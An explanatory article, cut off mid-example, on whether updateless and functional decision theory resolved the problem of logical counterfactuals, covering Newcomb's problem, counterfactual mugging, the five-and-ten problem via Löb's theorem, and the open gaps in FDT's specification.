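# Did updateless and functional decision theory settle the problem of counterfactuals? The disagreement among researchers

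## What a decision theory needs from counterfactuals

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. In most versions, the agent works out what would happen if it took each action, weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and picks the action with the highest total. This requires a statement of the form "if the agent did this, that would follow" for every action, including the ones the agent will never take. Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals, and how to evaluate them is an old problem in the philosophy of language. The problem gets harder when the agent is a computer program, or anything else whose choice follows from a fixed procedure, because it is then logically impossible for the agent to take any action other than the one the procedure selects.

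Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong in 2009. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed functional decision theory (FDT). Both belong to a family called logical decision theory (LDT), which treats a choice as the output of an algorithm. Some defenders hold that FDT is correct. Dai and several of MIRI's own researchers have said that the hard questions about counterfactuals remain, or have multiplied. Following that disagreement requires a few test cases and one theorem of mathematical logic.

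### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known test case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it, William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

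| | Predictor guessed one box | Predictor guessed two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats each act as a piece of news and asks how good the world looks given that news:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The Sᵢ are the possible states of the world (here, the million is in the box or it is not), U is the utility of an outcome, and P(S | A) is the conditional probability P(S & A) / P(A), which is defined only if P(A) is above zero. If utility is measured in dollars, taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and taking two boxes has an expected utility of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

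Causal decision theory (CDT) has a different kind of probability in the same place. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads as well, but the first toss does nothing to the second. On the causal view a choice should track what an act brings about and ignore what it merely indicates. Robert Stalnaker suggested the formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978:

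EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

"A > S" means "if the agent were to do A, S would obtain". The agent's act does not cause the earlier prediction, so the probability p that the million is there is the same for both acts. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. Lewis's 1981 version reaches the same answer without conditionals. It uses the formula EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts.

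Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, since anyone who took one box would have had another $1,000 by taking both. They say the same when the predictor is infallible. They can also grant that it is rational to become disposed to one-box before the prediction, while holding that one-boxing is still irrational after the prediction has been made.

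### An exact copy

The difficulty in Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on its strange predictor, since it also arises in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which two identical deterministic agents each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent cares only about its own payoff and knows that the other is identical.

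An agent following CDT assigns a fixed probability p to the other copy cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. But two of the four outcomes in this calculation cannot occur, because identical programs with identical inputs never differ. The only possible outcomes are 2 for each or 1 for each. Many decision theorists still accept defection here, because it gives the higher payoff whatever the copy does.

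Soares and Fallenstein, who were both at MIRI, take this as a refutation of CDT. They think the theory fails because it accounts for causal connections but not logical ones. They also think it prudent to cooperate with an imperfect copy that matches your act 90% of the time. In that case, the expected payoff is 1.8 conditional on cooperating and 1.2 conditional on defecting, so EDT also recommends cooperating. They still reject EDT because conditional probabilities also reflect correlations that are irrelevant to what an act would bring about.

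### Counterfactual mugging and updatelessness

In both cases so far, the agent chooses without knowing how the uncertain part turned out. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent already knows. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict your decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it would like $100 from you. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay the $100 on tails. You hear about the arrangement only after the toss, so you could not have committed to paying in advance. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a many-worlds universe, so you can't suppose that some other version of you is collecting the money.

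Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the agent has lost the toss, paying only loses $100. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the usual verdicts that an agent following CDT or EDT refuses and an agent following UDT pays.

An updateless agent chooses among policies, which are complete plans that assign an action to every observation the agent might make. It ranks them by the probabilities it had before it observed anything, then performs the action that the best policy assigns to what it sees. It uses the observation to look up its action but not to rank the policies again. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this can only help, because a policy can always prescribe exactly what an agent would do after updating, whereas an agent that always updates cannot imitate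 every policy.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of what theories of rational agency leave out when the agent is part of its own environment, describes a card game with the same structure but no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, under a scoring rule that rewards him for honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws Low, showing the card costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob at one half and costs her 25 cents. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is High, and she then loses a dollar. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while always hiding costs 25. Alice therefore does better on average to hide a Low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents in that round, because the policy of hiding it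 reduces what she would have lost had she drawn High.

The agent therefore has to consider what would have happened if it had seen something else, as well as what would happen if it did something else. This is fairly straightforward with a coin, which really could have landed the other way. Replacing the coin with a mathematical fact raises the question of logical updatelessness, which is whether the agent should keep to its policy despite facts it has learned only by thinking.

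### Why the alternatives are impossible

What a given program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 7 + 5 = 12. If the agent's program returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, then "this program returns 'two boxes' on this input" contradicts the program's definition. Anyone with the source code and enough time, including the agent, could derive the contradiction. A logical counterfactual, or counterlogical, is a statement about what would follow if such a fact were different.

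One can try to avoid counterlogicals by supposing only that the agent's hardware does something different while the mathematics stays the same. The standard formalization of CDT, which uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, does this. The modeller represents the agent's act as a single node, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets its value by hand, and works out the changes downstream. In the dilemma between copies, this changes one copy's act and leaves the other's as it was, a combination that cannot happen. To change both acts together, one has to suppose that the program the copies share gives a different output. FDT's formula uses a supposition of this kind, so it needs an account of what follows from a false mathematical statement.

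The existing accounts help little. If an agent is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) = 0. The conditional probability P(S | A) is then 0/0, so EDT's formula cannot assign A a value.

The usual philosophical semantics fails in a different way. It counts "if A were the case, C would be" as true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the statement is true by default. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible. Under this semantics, "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" is true. An agent can't base a choice on such statements. If a program cannot return "two boxes", then "If this program had returned 'two boxes', the agent would have received $1,000"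 is true by default, and so is the same sentence with a billion dollars in it.

Some philosophers accept this and attribute the apparent falsehood to a quirk in how people judge conditionals. Others add impossible worlds to the theory and must then say which impossible worlds are closer than others. A number of the philosophers who think that some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are false still count all those with logically impossible antecedents as trivially true. The 2025 revision of the encyclopedia entry calls the matter a live issue.

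### The five-and-ten problem

It is tempting to answer that an agent does not know what it will do until it has finished deliberating, so the impossible options look possible for as long as it matters. The five-and-ten problem shows why that is not enough. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, A and U, each with access to the other's source code. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A works as follows. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

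"if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. In fact, if the search runs long enough, it takes the $5 every time.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose □P means that P is provable in some fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb proved that if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P, or in symbols, □(□P → P) → □P. Everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves.

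The proof uses a standard construction of Gödel's to get a sentence B that is provably equivalent to "□B → P". If B is provable, then both "□B → P" and □B are provable, so P is provable too. This gives □B → □P. The theorem assumes □P → P, so □B → P follows. Since B is equivalent to □B → P, the system proves B. It therefore proves □B, and from □B and □B → P it proves P.

Now let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

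1. Suppose P is provable. Then A's search, if it is long enough, comes across the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
2. U therefore returns 5 as well, which makes the first half of P true.
3. A does not return 10. In classical logic an "if" sentence with a false antecedent is true whatever comes after the "then", so "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" is true too.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, which means that it proves □P → P.
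5. By Löb's theorem the system proves P. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

The logic is valid, and P is true of these two programs. But P is true only because A never takes the $10, and A treats P as information about what taking the $10 would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 is worth nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5, so further reasoning does not correct the error.

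The agent's default may seem rigged, since finding a proof is what makes it take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant concede the point and consider an agent that searches the shortest proofs first and acts on the first one it finds about the two options. That agent takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if the world program is replaced with one that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent takes the $5 again.

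Vacuous conditionals can also make an option look better than it is. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns Low, in a world where High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Because the program never returns Medium, a procedure that looks for the option with the best provable outcome can prove "if the program returns Medium, the payoff is 3", and may therefore identify Medium as the program's best choice.

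Another common suggestion is that real agents are never quite certain what they will do, since hardware can fail. This uncertainty removes the division by zero but does not make the resulting expectations sensible. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Or suppose an agent nearly always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is probably malfunctioning, so going right looks terrible, but an agent that goes left for this reason is reasoning badly.

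The agent does better if it is forced to try each action at random now and then, in a way it cannot foresee, because it then learns from experience what the actions lead to. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not predict a theft that comes from a rare random experiment, so it may go unpunished, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

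People have no difficulty choosing between the two bills. Asked what would happen if they took the $5, they may say something absurd ("I'd have to be blind!"), but this does no harm because they are taking the $10. The formal agent can hold equally absurd beliefs about the $10 while taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant address the objection that this is just bad programming, which a better agent would fix. They reply that anyone who compares agents from outside has already divided the world into an agent and surroundings in which other agents could be placed, and that making this division is most of the task. The agent on the inside cannot observe the division.

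### Verdict, family and specification

Whether UDT or FDT settled the problem of counterfactuals depends partly on what counts as settling it. A settlement could be a set of verdicts, such as taking one box, cooperating with your copy and paying Omega. It could be the right family of theory, whether causal, evidential or logical. It could also be a specification, an exact rule that takes a description of a world containing an agent and computes what the agent should do.

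Agreement on one of these leaves the others open. EDT and FDT both recommend one box in Newcomb's problem, so a person convinced of that verdict still has to choose a family. A person convinced of the family may still have no rule to apply. Soares and Fallenstein were in this position, since they argued for the logical approach and called UDT underspecified in the same paper. They also called CDT underspecified, because its causal graph needs a single node for the agent's act, which arises from many transistors or neurons. They thought the difficulty was considerably greater for UDT. Its graph has to show which parts of the world run the agent's algorithm, even if a copy is disguised or written in another programming language. It also has to show what changes for an opponent who mirrors the agent 80% of the time, and for programs that correlate with the agent without referring to it.

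Someone can therefore call FDT correct, meaning that its verdicts or the family of theories it belongs to are right, and still agree with a critic that nobody knows how to compute its recommendations. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no fully satisfactory formalization of logical counterfactuals existed. Three years later, Soares and Yudkowsky proposed FDT, which depends on logical counterfactuals.

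## From updateless to functional decision theory, 2009 to 2017

Updateless decision theory (UDT) began as a blog post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), in which Wei Dai tried to combine ideas from LessWrong's discussions into a theory less prone to paradox. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been working on a related theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), but Dai saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August and notes that it does not yet use the name UDT.

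### The agent as a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S. S can read its own source code and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must return a string Y. To choose its output, S must determine what happens if it returns Y instead of some other string Z when given X.

Some of the consequences are computational. If another program calls S with input X, it receives Y, and anyone who knows the program's code can trace how this affects the rest of the run. Other consequences are logical. The choice of Y also affects programs that call a different subroutine whose output always matches that of S, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. The physical universe is treated as another program, with S running somewhere inside it.

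The agent does not know which program its universe is, so its preferences cover a list of them: P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. An execution history Eᵢ is a record of one way Pᵢ could run, and a utility function U assigns a value to each combination of histories. For every possible output Y, a "mathematical intuition" subroutine supplies a probability distribution P_Y over these combinations. S returns the Y with the highest value of

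Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) × U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩)

In Dai's model of counterfactual mugging, the AI starts with $100 and can give it to Omega if the coin lands heads (Nesov's version has the payment on tails). If the coin lands tails, Omega adds $10,000, provided it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. The world-program calls S in the heads branch and Omega's prediction of S in the tails branch. If the two always match, paying leaves the AI with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Even if the match is imperfect, paying has the higher average with these sums if it raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

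The AI never updates its probabilities after seeing heads, so both branches keep their weight of one half. Dai's rule still gives the same answer as ordinary updating where ordinary updating is right. Suppose the AI has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white, under a logarithmic scoring rule. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red as the probability of red, as a Bayesian would. This is one half at first and four ninths after a red ball is drawn.

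The first version was flawed because S chose its output separately for each input. Suppose one copy of an agent receives input 1 and another receives input 2. Each answers A or B, and each wins $10 only if their answers differ. Neither input, considered alone, gives a reason to prefer A to B. If both copies break the tie the same way, they win nothing. Dai's revision, UDT1.1, chooses a whole map from inputs to outputs, such as "A on 1, B on 2", and then looks up the entry for the input it received. McAllister (2011) wrote out both versions formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*.

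### Why it looked like an advance

In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), Dai recalled that early UDT looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. Dai had started from anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to infer from one's existence or from one's place among several copies or observers. The same idea then seemed to solve counterfactual mugging and cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the world-program calls S twice, so the only outcomes to compare are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's program contains something logically tied to S, and S compares a full box with an empty one.

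The absent-minded driver shows how the idea applies to anthropic problems. A driver passes two identical exits and, at either one, cannot remember whether they have already passed the other. Suppose the first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3. This calculation doesn't require a probability that the driver is at the first exit. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) reduces UDT to choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility before conditioning on anything. AlephNeil, a LessWrong user, showed that this rule also leads an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to pay in counterfactual mugging. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents its theory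 as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. Other forum users complained that UDT leaves the original anthropic questions unanswered and turns them into questions about what the agent values.

### What its users said was missing

Dai identified two open problems in the post. One is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The other concerns the "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which Dai assumed the agent has. This subroutine estimates how likely each history is if S returns Y, even when S will not in fact return Y. Doing this properly would require a theory of logical uncertainty, which assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that an agent has not proved or refuted.

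Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) had the same dependence. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), posted six days after Dai's article, tells the agent to choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. It opens with Dai asking why Yudkowsky had not said earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. A TDT agent chooses an action for its current state of knowledge, while a UDT agent chooses a complete strategy.

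Games between several agents made the gap hard to ignore. Suppose A can cheat B, and B can then punish A. Punishing also harms B, so once A has cheated, B would rather not do it. An updateless B can still follow a policy of punishing, which deters an A that can predict it. But A can reason in the same way and adopt a policy of cheating no matter what it predicts B will do, expecting B to foresee this and see no point in punishing. Working out which of them succeeds requires knowing how each program's output depends on the other's. People working on UDT said at the time that the theory was missing an account of this dependence.

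In the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010), cousin_it listed five open problems, most of which Dai still considered open in 2023. One is a game in which two players each name a share of $10 and get nothing if the shares add up to more than that. A human can demand $9 from a superintelligence, which predicts the demand and settles for $1, so the better predictor does worse. Another is the general case of agents that know each other's source code. Vladimir Nesov agreed that this case couldn't be solved without a good understanding of logical uncertainty. cousin_it was still undecided about accepting UDT.

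### Policy selection and logical counterfactuals

In the paper that MIRI issued in 2014 and extended in 2015, Soares and Fallenstein separated UDT into two ideas and recommended research on both. The first was policy selection, as in UDT1.1. The second was replacing physical counterfactuals, which concern the agent's hardware, with logical ones.

They used two blackmail cases to show that an agent needs both. In the first, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher predicts the agent perfectly and releases the virus only if the agent would pay. Once the virus is out, an agent following CDT pays, since $100 million is the smaller loss. An agent that selects policies compares "always pay", which loses $100 million, with "never pay", which loses nothing because the researcher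 then doesn't release the virus. Policy selection is enough in this case, even with causal counterfactuals.

In the second case, the researcher predicts the agent's behavior from a stolen copy of its original source code. Even if the agent has since had a chance to rewrite itself, nothing it does now affects what the earlier copy does on a causal graph. A causal agent therefore sees no benefit in committing to refuse, and it pays even if it selects policies. It would see the benefit only if it assumed that the copy would reach the same conclusion as it does.

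Soares and Fallenstein tried two ways of making logical counterfactuals exact. One was a graph with a node for the algorithm, which runs into the difficulties about disguised and imperfect copies described earlier. The other avoids graphs by searching for proofs:

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, check each policy for a proof in Peano arithmetic that if the agent's algorithm selects this policy, the environment produces this outcome.
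3. Return the first policy that has such a proof. If no policy has one for any outcome, return the first policy on the list.

In the case of the stolen source code, the best outcome is a loss of zero. The algorithm returns "refuse" because there is a proof that refusing leads to that outcome, since the researcher's copy would also refuse, and no such proof for paying. The algorithm doesn't need to be told where its copies are, because the proof identifies them.

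This procedure has some protection against the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. If there were a proof in arithmetic that the algorithm never selects a certain policy, there would also be a proof that selecting that policy leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a falsehood. The algorithm would then select that policy, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that the algorithm never selects a given policy when it evaluates its own policies. The protection disappears when it evaluates some other program, as in the earlier example of the program that always returns Low.

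The procedure also needs an oracle to determine whether proofs exist, and it has trouble when outcomes are random or when other agents are searching for proofs about it. The natural fix is to use probabilities conditional on the algorithm selecting a policy, but this brings back the division by zero. Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate by returning a different output, and how the violation would affect other algorithms. They were not sure that the question had a meaningful answer.

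### Subjunctive dependence

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) renamed this approach and stated it compactly. They proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would have the best result.

Functional decision theory relies on a relation called subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, and they need not share a cause, since humans and aliens could build calculators independently. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, and the model and the agent are like the two calculators. If the model is imperfect,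 the dependence is weaker but still there.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, the writing depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink had the Paris one been green. An agent following CDT imagines its act changing along with whatever the act causes, whereas one following FDT imagines its function's output changing along with whatever subjunctively depends on that output.

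This requires the agent to suppose something impossible, that its function gives a different output from the one it really gives. Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent ask instead what would happen if it used a different function, which is at least possible. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the function that the agent really uses. To keep act and prediction matched, the agent would have to imagine that function behaving like its substitute, which is the same impossible supposition.

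### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories so that only the treatment of hypotheticals differs:

EDT(P, x) := argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT(P, G, x) := argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) := argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed, V is the utility of the outcome and E is an expected value. "Argmaxₐ" means the available action a with the highest expected utility. G is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. "Do" is Pearl's intervention, which sets one variable directly and recomputes only the variables that depend on it.

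The underlined expression names a variable in the agent's own model that represents FDT's output on these same inputs. This self-reference is harmless because an agent can have a variable for an output without knowing its value. A theorem by Stephen Kleene also shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function rather than on the physical act. CDT also conditions its beliefs on what the agent has observed, whereas FDT uses the observation only to select which output to intervene on, since the function has a separate output for each input. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, but they use the simpler one because the difference does not matter in the cases they discuss. They add that some functional decision theorists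 do not fully endorse these equations, and people later argued over whether FDT is one theory or a name for several.

### Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the hitchhiker

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to the agent's act and to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and the act and the box's contents together determine the payoff. Setting the function's output to "one box" makes the box 99% likely to be full, for an expected $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" makes the box 99% likely to be empty, for an expected $11,000, so the agent takes one box. These figures match EDT's. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because its graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction.

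The smoking lesion problem was meant to show that EDT's method is wrong. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. The cancer also occurs in 1% of people without the lesion, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The probabilities and payoffs have the same form as in Newcomb's problem, with refraining corresponding to taking one box and smoking to taking two. An agent following EDT therefore values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, and abstains for no benefit, while an agent following CDT smokes.

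For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different graph. The lesion gives the agent a utility function on which smoking is worth $1,000; without the lesion, smoking is worth −$1. The agent cannot tell which utility function it has, so the graph contains two possible decision functions, and the lesion settles which of them controls the act. No arrow runs from either function to the lesion or the cancer. Let p be the probability of having the lesion, and q the probability that the function of the agent without the lesion returns "smoke". The agent that has the lesion then compares

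smoke: p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + $1,000q)

refrain: p($10,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + $1,000q)

Smoking is better by $1,000p.

AlephNeil had reached the same verdict for UDT in 2010 by dropping the correlation between the lesion and the choice, and a commenter said this seemed like cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend abandoning it. In a population of agents following EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation EDT relies on would not exist.

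They prefer a case they call XOR blackmail, a version of one in Soares and Fallenstein's paper. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner will not. Given the letter, paying proves that there are no termites, so an agent following EDT pays. Agents following CDT and FDT refuse, because neither the act nor the function's output affects whether there are termites.

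FDT gives a different answer from both CDT and EDT in a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, an agent following CDT or EDT would refuse to pay, because paying would only lose it $1,000. The agent knows this in the desert, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves it to die.

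Yudkowsky and Soares compute FDT's answer on an equivalent problem, a version of Newcomb's in which both boxes are transparent. In the hitchhiker's terms, suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 and being left behind is worth zero. The agent in the city intervenes on the function's output for the input "I am in the city". If that output is "pay", the driver rescues the agent 99% of the time, and the expected value is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If it is "refuse", the driver mistakenly rescues the agent 1% of the time, and the expected value is $10,000, so the agent pays. To reach this answer, the agent gives most of the weight to a hypothetical in which it is still in the desert, though it can see that it is in the city.

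| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| XOR blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the last verdict mainly by pointing out that agents who pay get rescued. They add that agents following CDT or EDT would bind themselves to pay if they could, and that an agent should be able to act as it would have bound itself to. This argument appeals to reflective consistency, since they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use.

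An agent that follows FDT can knowingly take a large loss. Suppose a blackmailer threatens by letter to cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and sends the letter only if he predicts that the agent will pay. Under FDT, the agent should refuse even after receiving the letter. A policy of refusing costs less on average than paying, as long as the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment less than 0.1% of the time. But an agent with this policy that does receive the letter knows the prediction was wrong, and still loses the $1,000,000.

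### What the paper claims and what it leaves undefined

Yudkowsky and Soares state both their ambitions and their gaps openly.

| What they claim for FDT | What they say they cannot yet define |
|---|---|
| One rule prescribes one-boxing, smoking and paying the driver, without special adjustments. | An operator that takes a logical sentence, which may be false, and updates the agent's beliefs to represent it as true. |
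| Given a probability model and a theory of subjunctive dependence, FDT is a concrete step-by-step procedure. | A way to work out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. |
| They know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival. | A formal test of which problems are fair. |
| FDT is an important advance over CDT and EDT, and may be the correct theory of rational choice. | What it would formally mean for a decision theory to be optimal. |

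They call a problem fair, roughly, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in that problem. Fairness is hard to define formally. For example, a game could punish anyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would. The outcome depends only on the player's acts, but that FDT agent always loses. Until someone has a formal test for fairness, the claim that FDT does best in fair problems rests on examples.

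The first two gaps bear directly on counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with the missing operator, which they call "true", in the place where the final formula has "do". Since they cannot define it, they give the agent the graph G instead. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Take the agent's beliefs P, including its beliefs about the outputs of mathematical functions.
2. Take a graph G that shows what would change if the agent's function had a different output.
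3. For each action, set the function's node to that action and recompute everything downstream.
4. Calculate the expected utilities and take the action with the highest.

The gap is at step 2, where someone has to supply the graph. Given the graph, the other steps are ordinary probability and arithmetic. The graph already contains the answers to the counterlogical questions, because an arrow from the function to the prediction means the prediction would have been different if the function had returned something else. Dai's 2009 algorithm has the same gap at the "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which supplies a distribution for each output.

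CDT also takes a graph as an input, but Pearl has worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. An experimenter can change a suspected cause and watch what happens, whereas nobody can change what a function returns on a given input.

The standard cases avoid this problem because their descriptions specify the graph. In Newcomb's problem the modeller draws an arrow from the function to the prediction because the predictor models the agent's reasoning, but a lesion does not model anything, so it gets no such arrow. If the modeller added one, the same formula would tell the agent not to smoke. The probabilities alone do not determine which graph to use, since EDT uses the same distribution for both problems. FDT's advantage over EDT in the lesion case therefore comes from a judgement the modeller makes before applying the formula.

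Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though that may well be a contradiction. They also think that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions about how predictions of its behavior would change, which people do fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians does not quite fit, because a mathematician working on an open conjecture does not know which side is impossible, while an agent following FDT can be nearly certain that it will take one box and must still work out what would happen if its function returned "two boxes". The five-and-ten problem shows how badly an agent can go wrong when it can prove things about its own choice. Philosophers soon objected more strongly that the gap leaves FDT without content.

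### The same gap in 2020

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) brought FDT to the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new examples against CDT. In the title case, Death has perfectly predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will meet you there. CDT treats Death's location as independent of your choice, so whichever city you expect to choose, the other looks safer. Now suppose you can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would raise your chance of survival from zero to one half. On the versions of CDT that Levinstein and Soares discuss, you should decline, because each city already seems to offer at least an even chance. An FDT agent expects Death to be in whichever city its own decision function selects, so it buys the coin.

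Like the 2017 paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* admits that there is no full theory of counterlogicals or of similarity between algorithms. FDT needs a theory of similarity when a predictor runs only an approximation of the agent. Levinstein and Soares reply that the dependencies are clear in all the cases they discuss, since copies of one function must vary together whatever the right theory turns out to be.

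One of their examples limits the scope of that reply. In Murder Lesion, which they take from the philosopher James Joyce, you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Twenty percent of people have a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss; of people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

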